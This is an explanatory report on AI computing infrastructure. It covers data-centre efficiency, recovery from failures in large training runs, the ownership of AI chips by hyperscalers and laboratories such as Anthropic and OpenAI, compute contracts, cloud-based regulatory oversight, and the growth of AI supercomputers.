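Data centres used to keep their rooms at 18 to 20°C and let the servers' hot exhaust mix with the cold air. Internet companies saved energy by fairly simple means. They separated the hot air from the cold, let the cold side warm to between 25 and 30°C, used outside air when the weather allowed, and bought equipment that loses less power when converting voltage. One Google site reached a PUE of 1.24 in 2008. Ten years later, the company's data centre in Singapore, where the average monthly temperature rarely falls below 25°C, had a PUE of 1.18. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centres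 of all kinds, has put the average at a little over 1.5 in recent years.

Suppose that an owner has 100 megawatts of computers and lowers the PUE from 1.5 to 1.1. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, this saves:

100 MW × (1.5 − 1.1) = 40 MW

40,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.06 ≈ $21 million a year

PUE can be misleading because it counts the fans inside the servers as part of the computers. If a site's computers draw 100 megawatts, including 8 for fans, and everything else draws 10, its PUE is 1.10. If the owner replaces the fans with liquid cooling whose pumps need 2 megawatts, the computers draw 92 megawatts and the rest of the site draws 12. The total falls from 110 to 104 megawatts, but the PUE rises to 1.13.

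By 2018 Google was also counting the power lost inside its servers. A modern site drew about 1.23 watts for each watt that reached the electronic parts, compared with more than 3.2 at the average data centre a decade earlier. Eliminating the remaining losses would therefore have cut consumption by only another 19%.

The methods are also public now. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other building losses add just 8% to the power used by the computers in an AI data centre, whoever owns it. So good cooling gives the internet companies an advantage over owners of old computer rooms, but hardly any over competitors with new buildings.

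### Sharing machines between jobs

A company that runs many services can also share machines among them. Imagine 100 services that each need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 30. To be safe, each one wants enough servers for a demand three standard deviations above average:

Separately: 100 × (100 + 3 × 30) = 19,000 servers

If the demands are independent, their combined standard deviation is only √100 × 30 = 300, because some services are busy while others are quiet:

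Together: 10,000 + 3 × 300 = 10,900 servers

The same work would need 43% fewer machines if demands were independent. The true saving is smaller because most of a country sleeps at the same time. Companies fill the quiet hours with work that can wait, such as analysing records. Google's engineers reported in 2015 that a typical cluster would need 20 to 30% more machines if they kept urgent and postponable jobs on separate ones.

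Sharing still leaves a lot of capacity unused. Google measured two clusters of over 20,000 servers each in early 2013. The cluster running a typical mix of services mostly used between 10 and 50% of its processor capacity. The other, which ran large postponable jobs, was much busier. A half-idle server also wastes electricity, because its power use falls more slowly than its output.

Sharing capacity helps with AI inference, where demand rises and falls during the day. It does little for a large training run, which occupies every chip in its cluster for months. The useful output of such a run depends on how much of the time the chips spend training and how close they come to their peak speed while doing so.

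### What better utilisation is worth

Raising utilisation can save far more money than improving the cooling. If the owner of the 100 megawatts of computers raises their utilisation from 35 to 45%, they do 45 ÷ 35 = 1.29 times as much work. Colossus cost about $7 billion for 300 megawatts, or $23.3 million per megawatt, so the extra work would otherwise require new hardware worth:

0.29 × 100 MW × $23.3 million ≈ $670 million

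(The 300 megawatts include cooling, so the cost per megawatt of computers is somewhat higher.) If the hardware lasts five years, the gain is worth about $134 million a year, over six times the electricity saving.

The value of such an improvement grows with the number of chips, but the cost of writing the software barely does. The same ten percentage points are worth $6.7 billion to a company with 1,000 megawatts of computers, but only about $10 million to the owner of 1,000 H100s, who might reasonably decide not to hire a team of specialists. This is probably the best reason to think the largest companies are more efficient because they are large, though smaller owners can use whatever software and methods the large companies publish.

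### Custom chips and networks

Designing a chip also pays off only at a large scale. If a design costs $500 million, for example, it adds $500 to the cost of each chip when a company makes a million of them. If the company makes only 10,000, the design adds $50,000 per chip, which is more than the price of an H100.

Google's TPU contains a large grid of simple multipliers. Each one passes numbers directly to its neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. Google reported in 2017 that, in its own tests, its first TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the ordinary processors and GPUs of its time, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The GPU it tested had no special circuits for neural networks. Nvidia has since added them, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's chips compare.

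Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, makes broader claims. In *Google Cloud chief reveals the long game* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he says that Google has worked on TPUs since 2014, foresaw that energy would become a bottleneck, and designed its machines to do the most operations per unit of energy. He also says that doing AI well requires owning every layer, from energy and chips to models and applications, and that only Google offers them all. Kurian sells these services, and the article gives no efficiency figures to support him. Google did start early, but Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia's GPUs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have built leading models without owning every layer.

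A custom chip can save money even if it is no better than Nvidia's. Nvidia keeps roughly 70% or more of its revenue after paying to make its products, and a company with its own design avoids paying much of that margin. The saving comes from a kind of skill that only a very large buyer can afford to develop.

The companies also design their own networks. A switch with ten times the capacity can cost about a hundred times as much, so they build large networks from several layers of smaller switches. This makes messages between distant chips slower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster where a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone as to reach another GPU in the same rack, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Meta therefore keeps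 each copy of the model within one building or zone, so that only the exchange of gradients, which tolerates delay better, has to cross between buildings.

### Recovering from failures

A web service survives a broken server because its requests are mostly independent. In ordinary training every chip has to finish a step before the next one begins, so a single fault can stop the whole run. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each link between a GPU's network card and its switch fails only once in five years on average:

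5 years ÷ 100,000 ≈ 26 minutes

The first failure would therefore probably come within half an hour. Links that slow down without breaking also cause delays, because every other chip has to wait for the one with the slow link. *MCCL* cites one measurement in which slowdowns caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

To limit the work lost when a machine fails, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to continue. After a failure, they find and replace the faulty machine, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

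Meta published an unusually full record of this for Llama 3.1-405B. In 54 days on 16,384 GPUs the run stopped 466 times, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 came about once every three hours. Some 78% of them had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. GPUs and their memory were the largest group, with 268 of the 419 by the published counts, or 64%. (The text gives 58.7%, apparently because of a wrong percentage for one category.)

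Yet the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled almost every failure, and engineers had to intervene in a major way only three times. While training, the chips ran at 38 to 43% of their peak speed. Assuming 41%, a typical figure for the full cluster, utilisation over the whole period was at least 37% (0.90 × 0.41).

Meta had got better at this since its earlier runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts over 40 interruptions in two weeks when the company trained OPT, an older language model, on 992 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures for a run on about 32,000 GPUs, and for training on about 100,000. The rates below assume eight GPUs per server where the source counts servers:

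| Meta's training | GPUs | Unexpected interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | about 2.9 | |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 16,384 | 0.47 | over 90% |
| Later run | about 32,000 | 0.29 | 95–97% |
| At the largest scale | about 100,000 | 0.8 | 44%, or 80% with a new method |

The last row shows that experience at one size doesn't simply carry over to the next. At 100,000 GPUs, something failed every 18 minutes. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, partly because reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs. That could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. At that rate, a company that tripled its GPUs from 32,000 would have gained only about 38% more training time across all its GPUs.

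Meta's solution, similar to that of search engines, is to train several copies of the model in the cluster, each spread over thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only the copy using it stops, and the others keep training. The repaired copy fetches the current parameters from the others while they work through the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, and the shared update then leaves every copy in the same state. Salpekar and colleagues measured a stall of 3 minutes instead of 10 on 98,000 GPUs, and calculate that this raises the share of time spent training to 80%. The evidence on model quality is weaker, because they tested it with only 256 GPUs, where the effect was insignificant.

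Some faults don't stop the run. A chip may occasionally produce a wrong result without an error message, and the exchange of gradients then spreads the mistake to every copy of the model. Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on its first models of that name. It looked for them by repeating calculations exactly and comparing the results, and by testing idle machines. At Meta, 37 interruptions of this general kind came from seven servers, and some took days to trace. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

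Companies outside the United States have these skills too. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs training for up to 97% of the time, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its software replaces a whole group of suspect machines with tested spares before the exact fault is known, and leaves the investigation for later. It also saves a checkpoint at every step, which takes less than 0.9% of the training time, and can undo recent changes to the program, since engineers' mistakes cause many failures.

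The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra language models without all this, on a new cluster that it later opened to other users. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how staff had to resubmit the job by hand after each error, then wait in a queue until enough machines were free. Software could have automated part of this process. A queue is a sensible way to share a supercomputer among many scientists, but it is poorly suited to a training run that lasts several months.

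### How xAI built Colossus

The example of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, suggests that a company doesn't need decades of experience to build and run a large cluster. In October 2024 Nvidia announced that xAI had built its Colossus cluster, which then had 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and that training had begun 19 days after the first rack arrived. Nvidia supplied the chips and so had an interest in promoting the project, but Colossus was one of the largest clusters in the world, and it had twice as many chips by March 2025.

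xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory in Memphis. It bought finished servers from Dell and Supermicro and the network equipment from Nvidia, so it didn't need to design either. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Environmental groups objected that it ran them without air-pollution permits. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

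The hurry made financial sense. At Colossus's prices, 100 megawatts of hardware costs $2.3 billion and loses about $470 million in value each year over its five-year life, so starting six months earlier is worth about $230 million. The cooling improvement would take eleven years to save that much. If power from turbines cost an extra 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would add only $58 million a year to the power bill of a site drawing 110 megawatts.

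Colossus shows that a company with enough money can buy a leading data centre without having spent twenty years learning to build one. It is weaker evidence about how well such a company runs its chips, because xAI has published much less than Meta about its failures and the estimates for Grok 4 are too rough to work out utilisation. xAI also started with some experience, having hired researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, but those hires show that a company can lose this advantage when its staff leave.

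### What limits building in 2026

Money and speed help only so much when parts are scarce. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced AI chips, so a company that designs its own chips still has to wait for TSMC to make them. TSMC also joins many of these chips to their memory, a delicate step that has itself held up production.

Memory comes mainly from three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it could make in 2026. The shortage also affects the rest of the server, because high-bandwidth memory uses factory space that could otherwise make ordinary memory, and new factories take years to build.

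Electricity is the other limit. A company can build a data centre in a year or two, but connecting it to the grid often takes longer, because the grid operator has to study the effects and may need to build new lines. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Texas, where OpenAI's Abilene site is located, paused approvals of new grid connections in 2026.

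Large training runs are also hard to supply with power because their demand changes suddenly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a site's consumption can change by tens of megawatts in an instant when thousands of GPUs stop together to save a checkpoint or wait for data. According to Lichtenberg, Kurian said that some power sources can't handle the sudden demand of a training cluster. Batteries can smooth these jumps, but builders then have more equipment to find.

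When a site's power supply is fixed, better cooling is worth more than the electricity it saves, because the site can use that power to run more computers. With a 150-megawatt connection, a site can run 100 megawatts of computers at a PUE of 1.5 and 136 megawatts at 1.1, or 36% more. That is a larger gain than raising utilisation from 35% to 45%, if the owner can get the extra chips. If chips are scarcer than power, better utilisation is worth more, because it gets more work out of the chips the company already has. Established companies benefit in both cases, but a new data centre can have a low PUE from its first day, while even Meta took several years to approach high utilisation on 100,000 chips.

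## Who owns the capacity and how AI laboratories get it

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent most of them from hyperscalers, which also invest in the two laboratories, resell their models and often develop competing ones. The hyperscalers could therefore greatly influence who gets to build the most powerful AI.

### The five largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This was its latest figure as of the end of November 2026. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but perhaps 16 million were running because chips take time to install.

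Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits it with about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in its own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves nearly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together:

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
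|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | about 6.9 million | 34–35% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | 17% |

Nobody publishes a list of who bought which chips, so Epoch AI infers who owns them. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign. For the rest, it starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle.

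Large customers also pay 5 to 10% less for their servers, so they get more chips for each dollar. If they make up half the market and get 10% off, their number of chips is higher than their spending suggests by a factor of:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06

Epoch AI checks the results against the companies' accounts. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, which is hard to believe for a company rapidly expanding in AI. So Epoch AI raised the estimate to 13%.

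With so many such judgements, the total could easily be off by several percentage points. Another Epoch AI publication puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. But the share may have stopped rising. For most of 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle made up about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but in the quarter to January 2026 those four plus Meta made up only slightly more than half.

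AI capacity is even more concentrated than data-centre capacity in general. Synergy Research Group estimates that hyperscale operators control 48% of all data-centre capacity and will control 67% by 2031 (Broadband Breakfast, *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031*, 2026).

### The largest owner and the largest user

Owning the most chips didn't give Google's laboratory the most to work with. Epoch AI estimates how much computing five leading laboratories used in December 2025, for research and for serving their users:

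| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

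SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in 2026. OpenAI probably used the most computing, though its lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic and companies that use Google's own models. Google uses some of the rest to choose which advertisements and videos to show people. Meta also uses many of its chips to decide what people see on Instagram.

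The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity. The hyperscalers would own a great many chips even without these laboratories, and they have other uses for the hardware if a laboratory can't pay.

### Capital spending

In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large minority of its spending went on warehouses and other retail facilities. The companies don't say how much they spend on AI alone.

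The four largest companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times. After their first-quarter results, the newspaper put their planned spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, an increase of 77%. Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

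Even these companies are beginning to need outside funding. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which the five companies' capital spending grows about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grows only 23%. On that trend, spending would have overtaken cash around the third quarter of 2026. This projection is a simple extrapolation and does not consider whether the new data centres will earn enough to close the gap. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

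### How the laboratories came to depend on them

Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind gained access to Google's data centres, including the TPUs that AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol, but lost its independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had tried for years to win more legal autonomy and that Google had refused.

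OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly so that Google wouldn't dominate the field. Donations couldn't pay for the computing it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, which became its exclusive cloud supplier. By 2023 Microsoft had promised about $13 billion in total. Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products.

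Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, avoided committing to a single supplier. Google invested first, with about $300 million. Amazon invested $4 billion starting in September 2023 and another $4 billion a year later. Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main cloud supplier and to train models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their own management.

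### Investment that comes back as cloud fees

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The commission had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about these partnerships. The staff found that the laboratories had to spend a large part of the money invested in them on the investor's cloud services.

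Suppose that a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a laboratory, which then spends $8 billion of that on the company's cloud. If these services cost $5 billion to provide, the cloud company is out of pocket by:

$10 billion − $8 billion + $5 billion = $7 billion

The cloud company has paid $7 billion for shares worth $10 billion, and it reports $8 billion of cloud revenue. The laboratory gets capacity that no bank would have lent it the money for. The revenue is real because the chips do real work, but the laboratory could only pay because of the investment. If the laboratory fails, the cloud company loses both the value of its shares and a large customer.

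The staff also found that the cloud companies had received the right to be consulted, some control and exclusivity, and confidential technical and business information. The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for a laboratory to switch suppliers, and for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers.

Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google for sales. It sold $2.16 billion of its services through their cloud marketplaces in 2025, which was 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), the platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, which could influence how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they try to sell its models.

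Chipmakers now make similar deals. Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic after Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. Nvidia's rival AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity expected to cost more than $20 billion.

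But Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, while Amazon and Google together have invested tens of billions. Most of the money will now have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

### OpenAI's new suppliers

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier in January 2025 and kept only the right to match other suppliers' offers. In October 2025 it gave up that right, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI now also rents from Google and Amazon, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as its main suppliers in 2026.

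Oracle's role comes mostly from Stargate, a $500 billion plan that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. At the first site, in Abilene, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI rents the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had the computing power of about 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips by September 2025 and 510,000 by March 2026. The partners named five more American sites in September 2025. Stargate makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but OpenAI still doesn't own the capacity it uses at Abilene.

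CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It started by mining cryptocurrency. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 520,000 by the end of 2025, based on the company's power figures, because CoreWeave had stopped publishing the number of chips. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

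Neoclouds are only partly an alternative to the hyperscalers. Microsoft rents capacity from some of them and rents it out to its own customers, so it controls more capacity than it owns. The neoclouds also buy nearly all their chips from Nvidia, which holds shares in several of them, including CoreWeave. A laboratory that leaves a hyperscaler for a neocloud may therefore become more dependent on Nvidia.

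### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public gives an unusually detailed view of how a laboratory gets its computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out the contracts:

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | about $161 billion | only after a default |
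| Google | TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | only if Google breaks the contract |
| TPU providers, including Google | TPUs | $125–150 billion, estimated | not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | only for a breach or missed deliveries |
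| Nscale, a neocloud | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | only for a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda, a neocloud | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | partly |
| AMD | AMD | over $20 billion, expected | only if AMD breaks the contract |

The amounts total $782 billion to $807 billion, but that sum mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. Anthropic left its own total blank, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating such a sum as a fixed debt.

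Anthropic has many suppliers but depends heavily on one chip design. Slightly more than half of the total, between $401 billion and $426 billion, is for Google's TPUs. A large part of that money goes to Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them. Leasing TPUs through Broadcom gives Anthropic more control over the machines, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the TPUs if they fell behind Nvidia's chips.

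The contracts are also a gamble on growth, because Anthropic has promised to pay more than it can yet afford. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $67 billion a year. The company can easily pay its current bills, since it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

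### SpaceX as a supplier

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is the strangest of these, because SpaceX develops competing models. In May 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of the first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second. SpaceX's own prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper start, and let either side leave on 90 days' notice. If the first Colossus were all that Anthropic got, it would be paying:

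$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour

The true price is lower because of the share in the second site, but it may still be well above the usual H100 rental price of about $2. Anthropic has since expanded the agreement to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which it expects in December 2026.

SpaceX is now a large owner too. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing installed at the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Commits $74B To New AI Campuses*, and also rents capacity to Google. ABC Money's *SpaceX confirms $74bn data centre investment in Texas, Arizona* (2026) reports that the company invested roughly $48 billion in the first nine months of 2026, close to $40 billion of it in AI.

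In November 2026 the company announced two more campuses. It expects to spend more than $24 billion on one at its Starbase site in Texas, where construction has begun, and about $50 billion on the other in Cochise County, Arizona. At Colossus's early price of $23.3 million per megawatt, $50 billion would buy about 2,100 megawatts of data centre. UA.News' *SpaceX plans over $74B investment in US AI centers* reports that the Arizona site could eventually use 6,000 megawatts, so the $50 billion probably covers only part of it.

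Local opposition may be a bigger obstacle than money. The Arizona campus needs the county's approval, and 2,400 people have signed a petition against it, according to *Spacex plans AI expansion*. The state's attorney general asked the county's planning commission to postpone a vote due on 9 December until state and federal agencies had studied the effects. In Texas, the neighbouring city of Brownsville suspended new data centres for 90 days, but it had already removed the site from its territory at SpaceX's request, and the city of Starbase then annexed it. County commissioners voted three to two against negotiating a ten-year exemption from property tax.

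### Whether the suppliers can choose who builds frontier AI

The fear that suppliers will decide who can build the most capable systems rests mainly on the scarcity of computing capacity. If capacity were plentiful, a laboratory turned away by one company could go to another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. During such a shortage, sellers can choose their customers, and three of the largest sellers also develop their own models.

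Anthropic's prospectus partly supports this fear, although a prospectus has to list every serious risk, however unlikely. The company told investors that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut its computing or raised the price, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its contracts with those three protect it better against a sudden loss of capacity than its contract with SpaceX. The first Colossus alone equals a quarter of all the capacity Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and SpaceX can take it back on three months' notice once the initial period ends.

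Others point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already stopped depending on a single company. OpenAI went from one supplier to at least five, and Anthropic can choose among four kinds of chip. Anthropic is also moving from renting cloud services towards leasing dedicated data centres and chips directly. Both laboratories could make these changes because customers and investors gave them enough money to sign very large contracts.

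The suppliers also need the laboratories' business. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer. At the price agreed in May, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about 26% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the three months to September. A company that has borrowed heavily to build a data centre for one customer can't easily turn that customer away.

This mutual dependence may well grow. OpenAI and Anthropic used between 15 and 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in:

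ln(2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.4 years

It would reach 80% within five years. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two laboratories to control most of the available capacity by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Both forecasts depend on chip production and the laboratories' revenue continuing to grow extremely fast. If they came true, the companies that own the data centres would lose much of their power to the two laboratories renting them.

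New laboratories are in a weaker position. Renting a tenth of the computing capacity Anthropic used in December 2025 would cost about $2 billion a year at $2 an hour, and a start-up without customers has to raise that from investors. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, got its TPUs from Google, and Alphabet reportedly invested in it. So the cloud companies probably have little power to stop OpenAI or Anthropic now, but they still have a lot of influence over which new laboratories can compete with those two.

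### The British findings on cloud markets

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has looked at both the cloud market and these partnerships. In July 2025 it concluded that competition in cloud services wasn't working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier in a year. The CMA blamed technical differences between clouds and the fees customers pay to move their data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms made its software more expensive to use on rival clouds.

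These findings are about ordinary customers, and some of them hardly apply to a leading laboratory. At a typical fee of 5 cents per gigabyte, moving 10 million gigabytes of training data costs $500,000, a tiny fraction of a contract worth billions. The technical differences matter more, because engineers have to rewrite and retune a lot of software to move from Nvidia's chips to TPUs or Trainium. But a laboratory that runs several kinds of chip has already done much of this work.

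The CMA also examined whether Microsoft had in effect taken over OpenAI. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so the CMA couldn't investigate the partnership as a merger. One of its reasons was that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for computing.

### Cloud companies as go-betweens for regulators

The concentration that worries competition authorities could help safety regulators, who would have only a few companies to deal with. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies should help governments oversee AI by protecting models from theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of computing, checking what customers tell the government, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

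Much of this wouldn't require a cloud company to read its customers' programs. It already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because it has to send a bill. If a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days, the most it can do is:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, so the company could report the customer or ask what the chips are for. It is harder to tell whether the customer is training a new model or running an existing one. Heim and colleagues think the way the chips are used might reveal this, though a customer could try to disguise the patterns.

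The spread of contracts since 2024 has made the proposal harder to carry out. If the same customer rented 10,000 chips from each of five companies, each company would see at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have nothing to report. A regulator would have to collect the records and add them up, so neoclouds and companies abroad would have to take part too.

Google, Meta and SpaceX own the chips they use to develop their models. Their laboratories used about half of the five leading laboratories' computing at the end of 2025. No outside supplier keeps records of that half, so regulators would have to inspect the companies directly. Even a separate supplier would have a conflict of interest. A regulator might ask Amazon to cut off Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested billions, or ask Google to report on OpenAI, its strongest competitor.

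## Whether American companies' capacity is a national advantage

The American companies that own most of the world's AI chips buy them to earn money, not to strengthen the United States. They rent capacity to foreign customers and build some of their data centres abroad. Their chips are a national advantage only if they give the country something that other countries can't easily get in another way.

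### Counting AI supercomputers by country

Pilz and colleagues tried to find out which countries have the large AI supercomputers. They used a program to search Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" in successive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025, and repeated the search for individual countries. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of possible machines, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They also used company announcements, the TOP500 and Epoch AI's database of notable models. They included a machine if it was on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. They found about 500 from 2019 onwards and another 225 from earlier years.

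They worked out the growth rates from the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up:

| | Summit (US government), 2019 | Colossus (xAI), March 2025 | Projected leader, June 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance (exaflop/s) | 3.5 | 200 | 20,000 | 2.5-fold |
| AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | 1.6-fold |
| Power (megawatts) | 13 | 300 | 9,000 | 2.0-fold |
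| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | $200 billion | 1.9-fold |

The projection for 2030 continues these trends, and the building would add about $90 billion to the cost. Pilz and colleagues think manufacturers could supply the two million chips, which would be between 1 and 27% of a year's production by then. They expect electricity to be the main obstacle, because no industrial site uses close to 9 gigawatts, and they think companies will spread training over several sites instead. The trend held for at least the first year. It implied a machine equal to 500,000 H100s by June 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene passed that size in March.

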